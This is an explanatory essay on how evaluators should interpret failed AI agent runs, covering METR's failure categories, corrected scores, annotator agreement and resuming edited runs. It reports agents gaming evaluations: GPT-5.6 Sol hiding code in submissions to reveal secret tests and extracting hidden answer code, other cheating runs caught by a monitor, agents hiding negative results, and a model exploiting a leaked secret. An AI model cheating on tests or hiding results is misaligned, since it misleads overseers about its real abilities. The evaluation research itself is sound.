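Bugs always count as spurious failures. METR gives three tests for whether a model's bad habit, such as asking a nonexistent user for approval, also counts as spurious. An attentive person with no special knowledge of the task should be able to spot and correct the failure, GPT-4 should be able to learn to identify examples of it accurately, and it should recur, mostly in the same direction. An agent that always underestimates how hard tasks are meets the third test, but one whose estimates of how many tokens an approach will use are sometimes too high and sometimes too low does not, and METR lists this as a real failure.

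Failures caused by missing knowledge are simpler to classify. Such a failure is spurious if the evaluator could add the missing fact to the prompt for every task, as with today's date or an explanation of the tools, and real if the fact would help on only one task.

Some failures are still hard to classify. METR's guidelines list giving up with plenty of tokens left as a spurious failure, but giving up too easily on a particular approach as a tradeoff. A reader who sees an agent abandon a method and submit a poor answer could choose either label. The choice can matter a lot, because evaluators must correct spurious failures but may leave tradeoffs uncorrected.

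A failure's category can also change over time. The guidelines list the difficulty of compressing everything an agent needs on a long task into its context window as an example of a real failure. OpenAI later eased much the same difficulty on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings. Under METR's definition, a failure caused by an overly simple scaffold is real if a better scaffold would take a lot of work to design. A "real" failure is therefore one that the evaluator doesn't know how to fix easily, and the same failure by the same model becomes spurious once someone publishes an easy fix.

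METR said it had not yet run a full evaluation with this method, nor confirmed by experiment that the three categories are natural clusters or behave as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only." METR's *Resources*, a companion page, adds that sorting failures wrongly can make the estimate too high or too low, and that the method misses any fixable weakness that never shows up as a specific failure.

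*Ecdysis* (2026), which describes a system for improving scaffolds automatically, notes that a single transcript often can't show whether the scaffold caused a failure. It proposes that a failure pattern that recurs across different tasks is better evidence of a fault in the scaffold. *When Agents Fail* (2026) adds that the problem may be how the scaffold is paired with the model and task, since the ranking of scaffolds in its tests depended on both.

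Another check is whether the failure becomes rarer in a different scaffold. If it does, at least one scaffold can prevent some of it. If it doesn't, the model may be the limit, or the scaffolds may all lack something that would help. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) studied 100 research tasks and found that agents took shortcuts, such as circular validation and hiding negative results, at nearly the same rate in every system. None of the systems had an external check on the quality of the agent's method, so the comparison can't show what an agent would do in a scaffold that had one.

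### GPT-4o: about half the failures looked fixable

METR applied the categories in its 2024 evaluation of GPT-4o. The scaffold provided only a shell, Python and a tool for submitting answers. METR ran the agent ten times on each of 77 tasks, which ranged from looking up a fact on Wikipedia to training a classifier for monkey calls.

Trained annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classified 78 of these mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. It also labelled them by type, and the most common was bad reasoning, with 43 cases, followed by bad plans with 25 and submitting an answer too early with 18. In one run, the agent had to find the word that produces a given hash (a scrambled code that can't be directly reversed). It wrote a script to try combinations of letters, then immediately submitted a random guess, "fence".

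METR tested part of this classification. It took ten failed runs in which the agent had jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support. Whenever this happened, METR went back to that point, sampled new actions until one avoided the mistake, and let the agent continue. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the agent repeated the same action, or slight variations of it, until it reached the token limit.

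Most of the ten runs still failed after METR removed the mistake it had targeted. If repairs turned 40% of all 78 spurious failures into successes, about 31 of the 152 failed runs would succeed, or a fifth of them, although half had looked fixable. This estimate is very rough, because the 95% interval for a success rate based on ten runs extends from about 12% to 74%, and METR had chosen a type of mistake that it expected to be easy to patch. How much we can conclude from a resumed run is a separate problem, but the result is enough to show that a run with a fixable mistake would not necessarily have succeeded without it.

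The next evaluation, METR's test of OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, was harder to interpret. These early models, trained to reason at length before answering, did not outperform the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities." A small amount of work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) notes that METR expected its o1 results to be underestimates, partly because it had so little time to improve the scaffold. Sorting the failures gave METR good reason to distrust the score, but not a way to estimate how much higher it should have been.

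### Calculating a corrected score

How an evaluator treats spurious failures can change the score substantially. Suppose that of 100 runs, 40 succeed, 30 fail for real and 30 fail spuriously. The raw score is 40%, but it rises to 70% if the evaluator counts every spurious failure as a success.

This assumes that every repaired run would have succeeded. To relax the assumption, let $s$, $k$ and $f$ be the numbers of successes, real failures and spurious failures, and let $r$ be the chance that a run succeeds after its spurious failure is repaired. The corrected score is

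$$\frac{s + r f}{s + k + f}.$$

One way to estimate $r$ is to use the success rate of the runs that had no spurious failure. Of these 70 runs, 40 succeeded, so $r = 40/70$, or about 57%. About 17 of the 30 repaired runs would then succeed, making the corrected score 57% as well. This correction always gives the same score as discarding the spurious failures and scoring the rest, because setting $r = s/(s+k)$ reduces the formula to $s/(s+k)$.

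Throwing them away is only fair if spurious failures are as likely on easy tasks as on hard ones. Suppose that half the runs were on easy tasks and half on hard tasks, with these results:

| | Succeeded | Failed for real | Failed spuriously | Success rate without spurious failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 36 | 9 | 5 | 80% |
| Hard tasks | 4 | 21 | 25 | 16% |

The totals are the same as before, but repairing the 5 easy runs produces 4 more successes (80%), and repairing the 25 hard runs also produces 4 (16%). The corrected score is 48%, so repair adds 8 points instead of 17. If the spurious failures had clustered on the easy tasks, the corrected score would have been higher than 57%.

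There are good reasons to expect spurious failures on hard tasks. Hard tasks usually take more steps, so a buggy tool or a bad habit has more chances to end the run. Some failures that look spurious may also be a response to difficulty. METR observed that GPT-4o sometimes gave up abruptly in the middle of a reasonable effort and sometimes when it seemed to be running out of ideas. A prompt to keep going could help in the first case, but in the second the agent would still lack an idea. This may partly explain why Rodionov's reminder to continue helped on ARC-AGI-3 but had small and mixed effects on command-line tasks.

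The evaluator could make the correction separately for each task, but with ten runs per task, each estimate of $r$ would be very noisy. And if every run of a task failed spuriously, the evaluator would have no other runs from which to estimate $r$.

The formula also assumes that the repair doesn't break any of the 40 successful runs. In *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that a change to a scaffold can remove one recurring failure and introduce others. Their system reads failed runs, traces each failure to a part of the scaffold and writes a patch, which it accepts only after checking for new failures. In their running example, an agent sends a payment request in a simulated app. The code catches the resulting error, so the step doesn't crash, but no payment is made. A scaffold that checks for evidence of the payment before letting the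 agent finish could prevent this.

Chen and colleagues report improvements of 6.3% to 18.4% over the original scaffolds on four benchmarks. This is the best evidence here that failed runs contain usable information about what a better agent would avoid. It's stronger evidence than a corrected score because they built the repaired agents and ran them. Their results don't show that a reader could have predicted the size of each improvement from the failed transcripts alone.

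### Early errors hide later ones

The looping in METR's patched runs had not stood out in the original transcripts because the agent had made a different mistake first. In general, a failed run shows how the agent handled the task up to its fatal error. After that, it mostly shows what the agent does when things have already gone wrong.

Suppose a task has five stages, and the agent gets through each with probability 0.8, whatever happened before. It completes the task in $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of runs, and fails at the first stage in 20%. An evaluator who considers the first-stage failures spurious and counts those runs as successes would report 53%. But if someone fixed the first stage completely, the agent would still have to get through the other four, so it would complete the task in only $0.8^4$, or about 41%, of runs.

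Counting the failures in the transcripts by cause would also overstate the importance of early causes. About 30% of the failures would happen at the first stage and only 12% at the fifth, although all five stages are equally hard, because fewer runs reach the later stages.

The decisive mistake often comes early. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench by seven models in three scaffolds. Annotators marked the error that determined the failure, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign that something was wrong. The median was step 7 for the decisive error, about step 12 for the point of no recovery, and about step 16 for the first visible sign. Runs in the whole dataset, including successful ones, averaged about 35 steps, so most of a typical transcript comes after the decisive error. A reader who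 looks for the cause near the first error message will often look too late in the run.

A repaired agent may also make fewer of its usual later mistakes, because an early error can cause later ones. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which earlier errors raised the error rate at later steps in models that don't reason at length first, while the accuracy of Qwen3 in its reasoning mode stayed relatively stable over 100 turns. When early errors do cause later ones, fixing the first stage also helps at the later stages, and the figure in the five-stage example would be above 41%. The failed transcripts can't show whether the later errors would have happened anyway, because the early error is present in all of them.

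### Do different readers sort the failures in the same way?

Two people who read the same transcript usually agree about whether the agent succeeded. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the readers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students judged whether agents operating a computer had completed their tasks, and kappa was between 0.77 and 0.88 for three agents.

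Agreement is lower on why a run failed. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports an initial kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4, mainly because boundary cases were ambiguous and annotators interpreted the detailed categories differently. Agreement between a person and a language model on just the name of the failure was much higher, at 0.72 for cases from the literature and 0.81 for cases from GitHub.

Zhao and colleagues also report high agreement, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.94 on their main labels. But both annotators started from labels drafted by Claude Opus 4.6. Two people who correct the same draft will agree wherever neither changes it, even where it is wrong. The annotators would probably have agreed less if each had started from the transcript alone.

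Raw percentages can be misleading too. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, had two people and a language model apply 17 error labels to 42 runs. The two people agreed on 86.8% of the decisions, and the model agreed with them 88.0% of the time on average. But most labels don't apply to most runs, so readers would often agree by chance. If each reader had applied each label to a random 15% of runs, they would have agreed about 75% of the time. Under that assumption, 86.8% is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The results do suggest that the model was about as consistent with the people as they were with each other.

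Evaluators are likely to rely on models to read failed runs, but different models often disagree about what went wrong. For *ReCast* (2026), three models each named the step that caused the failure in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs, about half. Two agreed on another 346, and a person had to decide the remaining 384. In *BenchTrace* (2026), two models labelled the type of failure, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across six kinds of task. Those figures cover only failures that both models had located in roughly the same place, so they leave out disagreements about which mistake mattered.

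Even a correct label may not identify what ended the run. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the model found repetition in 36.8% of failed runs on difficult exam questions in one scaffold and 39.4% in another. It found an exhausted budget in 13.0% of failed runs in the first scaffold and none in the second. Agents in the second scaffold repeated themselves about as often without running out of budget, so fixing repetition might rescue fewer runs than the number labeled with it.

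METR's categories require even more from readers than these labels do. To call a failure spurious, a reader has to say what went wrong and predict that a small change would prevent it on nearly all tasks. This depends on good agreement about what happened, but readers who agree on that could still share a mistaken view of what is easy to fix.

### Models are too optimistic about other agents

An evaluator might also ask a model directly whether a repaired run would succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They had agents attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult software changes, then asked the same underlying model to inspect each solution and estimate the chance it was correct. The inspecting agent could read the files but couldn't run the tests.

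All three models greatly overestimated their success rates. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% on average, but only 35% of its solutions were correct. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and succeeded 22% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and succeeded 27% of the time.

If an evaluator used estimates like these for $r$ in the invented example, the error would carry over to the corrected score, which would be about 62% with $r = 0.73$ and about 50% with $r = 0.35$. A model's bias in judging repaired runs may differ from its bias in judging finished solutions, but there is no obvious reason for the bias to disappear.

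Given a set of runs with known results, an evaluator can rescale a model's estimates of success so that their average is about right. It is harder to make the estimates informative about individual runs. Kaddour and colleagues measured how often a model gives a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. For finished solutions, the figures were between 51% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%. Seeing half-finished work didn't reliably help either. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17% between a quarter and three quarters of the way through a run, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed.

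Asking the model to look for bugs first made it less overconfident. In one case, an incorrect solution added a missing field to the list of data that a website fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that other code would still drop the field from the output, and gave it 25%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the new prompt lowered the estimates for correct and incorrect solutions by nearly the same amount, so the model became less optimistic but no better at telling them apart.

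### How rescoring runs changes the headline figure

METR's later evaluations show how much these judgements can affect a published result. In November 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. When it read failed runs by an earlier version of the model, it found that some tasks were ambiguous or required tools that the agent didn't have. Removing seven such tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. It also raised GPT-5's time horizon by about the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models changed little.

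METR called this procedure "highly biased" because it had looked only at failures. Failed runs can show where a task's scoring rejects correct work, but not where it accepts incorrect work, so the corrections nearly always raise the score.

METR also looked for successful runs in which the model had cheated. A monitor based on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs, and people confirmed cheating in 14 of them. Scoring those 14 as failures lowered the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to roughly the published figure. If METR had instead counted all the cheating runs as successes and removed the seven faulty tasks, the time horizon would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly twice the published figure.

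In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

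| How METR scored cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Each option makes a different assumption about how a nearby agent that can't cheat, perhaps because someone has fixed the test environment, would have done in these runs. Scoring the runs as failures assumes that this agent would never have solved the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it always would have. Discarding them assumes that it would have succeeded as often as the original agent did in its honest runs of the same task. This is the calculation that gave 57% in the invented example, applied to each task separately. The interval is so wide because, after METR discarded the cheating runs,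 none remained for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also thought the amount of cheating could depend on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so a similar agent with slightly different instructions might produce a different set of runs to rescore. METR judged the model's capabilities from other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that its software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

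## What does changing one step of a run and resuming it prove?

Someone who calls a failed run fixable is predicting that it would have succeeded without a particular mistake. An evaluator can test this by going back to the mistake, changing it and letting the agent carry on. METR did this with ten of GPT-4o's failed runs, and four of them succeeded. But that result doesn't show how many would have succeeded if the agent had tried again from the same step without the change.

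### How the experiment works

The evaluator restores the agent's conversation and its environment (the files, programs and databases it can affect) to their state just before the chosen step, then changes one thing, such as the model's action, a tool's output or an instruction, and lets the agent continue on its own. Because the model's output is partly random, the evaluator has to repeat this many times, and also resume the same number of runs from the same state without the change. Runs with and without the change should have the same remaining budget, since extra tokens alone could make a failing run succeed.

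The second group is necessary because the evaluator has picked a run that failed, and it may have failed through bad luck. Suppose 13 of 20 changed runs succeed. If 4 of 20 unchanged runs also succeed, the change accounts for only 45 of the 65 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{20} + \frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{20}} \approx 0.139,$$

so the 95% interval runs from roughly 18 to 72 points. The change almost certainly helped, but even 40 resumed runs leave its size very uncertain.

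Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used this comparison to test how well models can repair other agents' failed runs. The agents do office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding late deliveries when an outdated policy document contradicts the current one. A second model reads a failed run, chooses a step and proposes an action to replace the agent's own. The agent then resumes $k$ times after the new action and $k$ times after its original one. If $n_{\text{new}}$ runs in the first group and $n_{\text{old}}$ in the second succeed, the repair scores

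$$\frac{n_{\text{new}} - n_{\text{old}}}{k}.$$

Canale and Soulis used $k = 5$ runs per group. That is too few to learn much about any single failure, so the useful figure is the average over all 62 failures in the benchmark.

The share of unchanged resumptions that succeed depends heavily on how the evaluator chose the failures. To exclude failures caused by bad luck, Canale and Soulis kept a run only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and at most one of five unchanged resumptions succeeded. In the runs they kept, the success rate of unchanged resumptions averaged 3.5%. An evaluator who takes every failure from a single pass through a benchmark should expect a higher rate.

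The evaluator must also decide what "unchanged" means. Canale and Soulis force the agent to repeat its original action and then let it continue, but an evaluator could instead let the agent choose again at that step. Suppose an agent opens the wrong document once in ten attempts. Almost any correction will look effective compared with a group forced to open that document, although an agent free to choose again would usually have avoided the mistake. Forcing the action therefore measures how much damage the action did. To measure how much the edit adds to a plain retry, the evaluator has to let the agent choose again. This second measure is usually more relevant to nearby agents, because adding a retry to a scaffold is easy. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses the free choice to find harmful steps, by resampling a step from the same model and measuring how far the distribution of outcomes shifts.

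### Editing runs with Docent

Transluce's tool Docent helps a user find steps that might be worth changing. Its summaries mark places where the agent made a mistake, did something unexpected or made important progress. A user can also search all the transcripts by asking a question in plain language, such as whether the agent ever did anything irrelevant to the task. A large model then proposes categories for the results, and a smaller one sorts the results into them. Meng and colleagues warn that the summaries often contain false positives, so a marked mistake may not be real. To test one, the user edits the transcript at that point and restarts the agent from a snapshot of its virtual machine that Docent saved during the original run.

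The *Docent agent* page of Transluce's Docent documentation describes a first check that takes fewer resources. A user asks to compare GPT-5.1 Codex's failed runs on Terminal-Bench with GPT-5 Codex's successful runs on the same tasks, and asks whether avoiding the mistake in the failed runs mattered to the successes. If the successful runs contain the same mistake, it probably didn't decide the outcome.

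Meng and colleagues first used Docent to group the reasons GPT-4o got stuck on the InterCode security puzzles. Many involved missing software, so they grouped the programs the agent had tried to call. Installing these programs and turning on the internet connection raised the score to 78%, but the agent still failed 11 of the 79 tasks in all five runs.

Meng and colleagues read these 11 by hand and judged four to be broken, though the benchmark had counted all four as GPT-4o's failures. In Task 15, the agent found the right answer, but the stored answer contained a formatting error. In Task 59, the agent had to find who owned an internet address, and the owner had changed since the task was written. The other two required the agent to look at images, which the scaffold didn't support.

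They then tried editing runs of the remaining seven tasks.

| Task | What went wrong | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | The agent read octal numbers as decimals. | They encouraged it to consider other encodings. | Solved |
| 69 | It didn't find the useful form of an encryption equation. | They told it to rewrite the formula. | Solved |
| 70 | It couldn't mount a filesystem, then ignored a suspicious file. | They suggested a tool, then hinted at data hidden in unused disk space near the file. | Solved |
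| 71 | It found a file named "hidden" and didn't open it. | They pointed to the file. | Solved |
| 79 | Its code relied on variables that no longer existed. | They corrected its code three times. | Solved |
| 85 | It couldn't decode a long PowerShell script. | They tried to help with problems in the scaffold. | Not solved |
| 86 | It couldn't break a cipher. | They hinted at the standard method. | Not solved |

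The failures all had the same score, but the edits show that some were much closer to success than others, and that for Task 86 even naming the right method wasn't enough. We can't tell how much each edit helped, because Meng and colleagues report no matching group of runs resumed without an edit. The five earlier failures are only a partial substitute, because an agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

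An edit can also show that a success was misleading. In Cybench, a set of harder security tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was supposed to attack a blogging service to obtain a secret string. Instead, it found the string in a configuration file accidentally left in its environment. Meng and colleagues removed the string from the tool's output and resumed the run ten times, and Claude failed every time. If Claude had a 26% chance of solving the task without the leaked string, it would fail all ten attempts only about 5% of the time, so its chance was probably below 26%.

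Meng and colleagues used the same method to study a refusal in AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will help with harmful requests. In one run, Claude looked for a file that didn't exist, received an error message with the folder name "harmful_tools" in the file path, and then refused to plagiarise a short story. When they deleted the revealing part of the path, Claude no longer refused. An agent working for a real user wouldn't see that clue, so the refusal was poor evidence about what such an agent would do.

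### How often do edits rescue a run?

*ToolAnchor* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) replaced a single decision in an agent's run and left everything before it unchanged. The agent was Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-source research agent trained to search text, to which the researchers had added three image tools. It mostly kept to its old habits. In one example, it located a character in a picture and ran an image search, then dismissed the results as too generic and went back to text searches.

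For each failed run, a stronger "teacher" model read the whole transcript and picked the round where a different decision might have helped. In a separate step, the teacher wrote a new thought and action for that round, seeing only the earlier history and not the later rounds or the correct answer. The environment executed the new action, and the original agent continued from there.

| 100 failed runs from each set | Text search | Visual search |
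|---|---|---|
| Original decision | 4% | 11% |
| New decision from GPT-5 | 6% | 17% |
| New decision from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9% | 23% |

All four changes are improvements, but three could be due to chance if each rate comes from 100 single attempts. The other, an increase from 11% to 23%, has a 95% interval of about 2 to 22 points if we treat the two groups as independent. Most failed runs still failed even with a better decision from a stronger model.

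Liu and colleagues then collected successful edits to use as training data. They gave the agent three attempts from each edited point, and 33.67% of the edits led to at least one success. A judge model read the successful runs to check whether the new decision had contributed. It credited about 95% of the successful edits, or 31.98% of all edits. In the earlier comparison, though, unchanged runs succeeded about half as often as changed ones, so perhaps half of the successes would have happened without the edit. The two experiments used different samples, but the contrast suggests that having a model read successful runs is a poor substitute for using a control group.

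In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) edited plans and instructions instead. They used Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator agent directs others that browse the web or handle files. Their program divides a failed run at each point where the orchestrator made a new plan. For each part, a model guesses what went wrong and rewrites the plan or an instruction, and the system resumes from that edit three times. About 18% of the resumed runs succeeded on two sets of harder web questions, and 27.5% on easier ones. With a different multi-agent system, 49% succeeded on mathematics problems.

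These are success rates after an edit, and Ma and colleagues don't subtract the success rate of unedited resumptions. This matters most for the mathematics problems, because the system failed only 214 of 2,400 on its first pass, and some of those were probably problems it would usually solve. Ma and colleagues compared their edits with two methods that criticise the final answer and try to improve it, and neither method corrected any of 26 failed runs. But both methods start at the end of the run, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if the system resumed from the middle without an edit.

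A failed edit can have several explanations too. In one run, the model guessed that the browsing agent hadn't found a data file, so it told the agent to open the file. The agent had already opened it. It followed the instruction anyway and failed again, which refuted the guess. In another run, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down only one page, so the instruction may still have been right. Across the three sets of web questions, between 29% and 67% of the tests were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the edited instruction.

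### Can a model find the step that mattered?

Resuming a run from every step takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried asking models to identify the decisive step from the transcript. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems for a benchmark called Who&When. They define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success, and if a run has several, they take the earliest.

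The best method named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Accuracy fell as runs got longer, and approached zero for runs of 93 to 130 steps. Some of the errors were easy to fix. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes named a step number higher than the number of steps in the run. When they numbered the steps and repeated the annotators' instructions in the prompt, its accuracy on one part of the benchmark rose from 6% to 24%. GPT-5 did no better on that part, but reached 46% on the other, where runs had at most ten steps.

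The labels are also uncertain. Three experts chose the decisive steps by reading the runs, without resuming them, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. When Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the cases, they considered 14 labels uncertain, mostly because the system had tried several strategies and made a different mistake in each. The definition also assumes that the agent acts correctly after the correction, but a resumed agent may make another mistake.

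One response is to get labels from experiments. *AgenTracer* (2025) builds its training data by replaying failed runs with corrections and deliberately inserting errors. It reports that a small model trained on this data outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%, and that the model's feedback improved existing multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis drop the labels and score a model on whether its proposed action rescues the run. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, and there were 5 of the 62 failures that no model could repair. No difference between models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the ranking means little. The result is much better than the accuracies on Who&When, but the models were newer and the test was different. On Who&When a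 model must name the same step as the annotators, whereas in *ReplayRCA* it can choose any step where changing a single action would help.

### Some failures have no decisive step

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested directly whether failures have a decisive step. They ran a coding agent on software bugs from SWE-bench Verified and resumed 47 of its failed runs from many different steps, an average of 331 times per run. Let $V(h_t)$ be the chance that the agent succeeds when it continues from its history after step $t$ with the remaining budget. The loss at step $t$ is

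$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t).$$

In a failed run, $V$ ends at zero, so the losses across all steps add up to the agent's initial chance of success. An agent that began with a 60% chance might lose 50 percentage points in one bad decision, or 5 points at each of 12 steps. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if its largest loss is at least half of the total, and erosion otherwise. Only a cliff has a decisive step that an evaluator can look for.

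They then asked four models, including GPT-6 Astra, to mark the first mistake in each run. Of the models' 162 labels, only 7 fell on the step with the largest loss, and another 43 came after the agent had almost no chance of success left. Shen and colleagues measured 95 labelled steps more closely and found no loss at 64 of them and a loss of 20 points or more at only 4. These measurements are noisy because each estimated chance of success may rest on as few as 16 resumed runs. A real loss of 10 points could look like no loss about a third of the time. Even so, these results would be very unlikely if most of the labelled steps had large losses.

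A human annotator did little better, since five of the ten steps measured from that person's labels showed no loss. These labels marked the first mistake, which can be a real mistake that the agent would usually recover from. GPT-6 Astra also found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs.

The opposite problem is that several different edits may each rescue the same run, as Ma and colleagues found for some failures. If an agent adopts a wrong idea at step 10 and never checks it, an evaluator might rescue the run by correcting the idea at step 10, prompting a check at step 20, or pointing to contrary evidence at step 30. Each experiment would show a real effect, but none would identify a single cause. The rule in Who&When would choose step 10 only because it came first. *Causal Agent Replay* divides credit among the steps with Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over the different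 orders in which an evaluator could change the steps. The paper validates this method only on artificial cases where the correct division was known.

If many different edits to a run would work, more changes to the scaffold might help. This is an advantage when estimating what similar agents could do. It is a problem only if someone takes one successful edit as proof that the other steps were sound.

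### When a resumed run misleads

The experiment depends on the evaluator restoring the earlier state exactly. Shen and colleagues tried to do this by repeating the recorded commands in a fresh container and comparing each output and the changed files with the record. This worked for 70 of 94 runs. They dropped the rest, which printed values that changed each time. Agents that operate a graphical interface are harder to restore, since a replayed action can arrive before the interface is ready. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) allows up to three more attempts when a replay no longer matches the original run. Restoring a snapshot of the agent's machine avoids the replay, but it can't undo changes outside the machine, such as an updated website or an email that someone has read.

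*SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of recovery from errors, checks recorded tool outputs, database values and a fingerprint of the restored state before the model acts. The runs that pass these checks come mostly from environments that behave predictably, so their recovery rates may not apply to agents on the open internet.

An edit may also supply part of the solution. The reminder in Task 71 to look at a file the agent had already found revealed much less than the hint about disk space in Task 70, which Meng and colleagues found by searching the web. Canale and Soulis limit this by letting the helping model supply only one action and deleting its free-text explanations, so it can't pass the agent a plan. The action can still reveal something, since opening the right document shows the agent that the document matters. The next section discusses how much help a hint contains.

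A third difficulty is that the edited history may be one the model would never produce. In Task 79, Meng and colleagues corrected GPT-4o's code three times, which they describe as teaching the agent through the transcript. The agent then continued from a history that showed it working carefully. Its success is good evidence that GPT-4o could follow such an example, but weaker evidence that it would succeed after a general instruction to print its results. The new decisions in *ToolAnchor* have a similar problem, because a stronger model wrote them.

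Sampling new actions from the agent's own model until one avoids the mistake, as METR did with GPT-4o, ensures that the model can produce the replacement action. The number of samples needed also shows roughly how often it does so. If one in three samples avoids the mistake, a scaffold that proposes several actions and picks the best might often find one that does. But the edited run is weak evidence about any agent that someone is likely to build if only one sample in a thousand avoids the mistake.

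### From one rescued run to a better scaffold

A successful experiment with a control group shows that this run could have been rescued from this state, but not that a general change to the scaffold would rescue similar runs. An editor can write a different correction for each failure, whereas a scaffold needs one rule that works without anyone reading the transcript. The rule will also apply to runs that were going to succeed, and may cause some of them to fail.

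To find such a rule, the evaluator must first decide which failures are similar. *ProbeAgent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that analyses data but never exports the result as a CSV file, and in another task queries a database but never exports the result as a JSON file. These are the same error, and a reminder to deliver the output might fix both. An agent that tries to write the file and fails also ends up with no file, but it needs a different correction. *ProbeAgent* uses its explanation of one failure to write new tests, which can show whether the same error appears on other tasks.

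The editor also knows that the run failed, information a working scaffold doesn't have. To test how much this matters, Canale and Soulis had five models supervise runs as they unfolded, mixing the 62 failures with 25 successful runs. The supervisor saw each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before it happened and could replace one action per run. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing known failures but the worst of the five live supervisors, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. An evaluator who had used its repairs to predict how much it would help as a live supervisor would have been too optimistic.

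Shen and colleagues found a similar gap in testing when to abandon a run and start again. Restarting at the point chosen from their measurements raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, but finding that point took hundreds of resumed runs, more than any ordinary scaffold could do. A scaffold could use little compute by restarting at a step marked by a model, but this lowered the success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points.

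Only rerunning the agent with the general change on held-out tasks can show that the change works beyond the failures that inspired it. The improvement on InterCode doesn't meet this standard, because Meng and colleagues chose the software packages based on what the agent had tried to use on those same tasks. Ma and colleagues gave their browsing agent a tool for scrolling to the bottom of a page and improved how it handled PDFs. Their system could then solve three cases that had been inconclusive, but those cases had helped to suggest the changes, so they can't show how often the changes would help elsewhere.

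Liu and colleagues came closer, although they changed the model rather than the scaffold. They trained the agent on the edited decisions that had passed their checks, then with reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for correct answers on practice tasks. On separate benchmarks, its visual search score rose from 16.6% to 28.8%. Reinforcement learning without the edited decisions reached 21.6%, so the edits appear to have contributed about 7 of the 12 points. The agent also improved by 4.2 points on GAIA and 2.5 on a text-search benchmark, where it had to make every decision itself.

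## What does success with hints say about success without them?

A hint is information or a choice that an agent receives from outside. Several of the edits to GPT-4o's runs contained hints, such as the suggestion to look for data hidden in unused disk space. When an agent succeeds with a hint, the evaluator learns that the agent could do the rest of the task. How far this result applies to other agents depends on whether anyone will give them the same hint.

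If nobody will, the evaluator wants to know how often the agent would succeed alone, and has to discount the hinted success for the help. Let $\pi$ be the chance that the agent thinks of the hint's content by itself, $S_1$ its success rate once it has that content, and $S_0$ its success rate otherwise. Then

$$P(\text{success alone}) = \pi S_1 + (1-\pi) S_0.$$

Runs with the hint measure only $S_1$, the agent's success rate once it has the idea. Suppose $S_1$ is 60%, and the agent would think of the idea itself in one run out of ten. Its success rate without the hint is then 6% if no other approach works, but 24% if other approaches work in a fifth of the remaining runs.

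If the next agent will have the hint in its instructions, no discount applies, because the model with the hint is a nearby agent and $S_1$ is its score.

### Guidance that stays in the instructions

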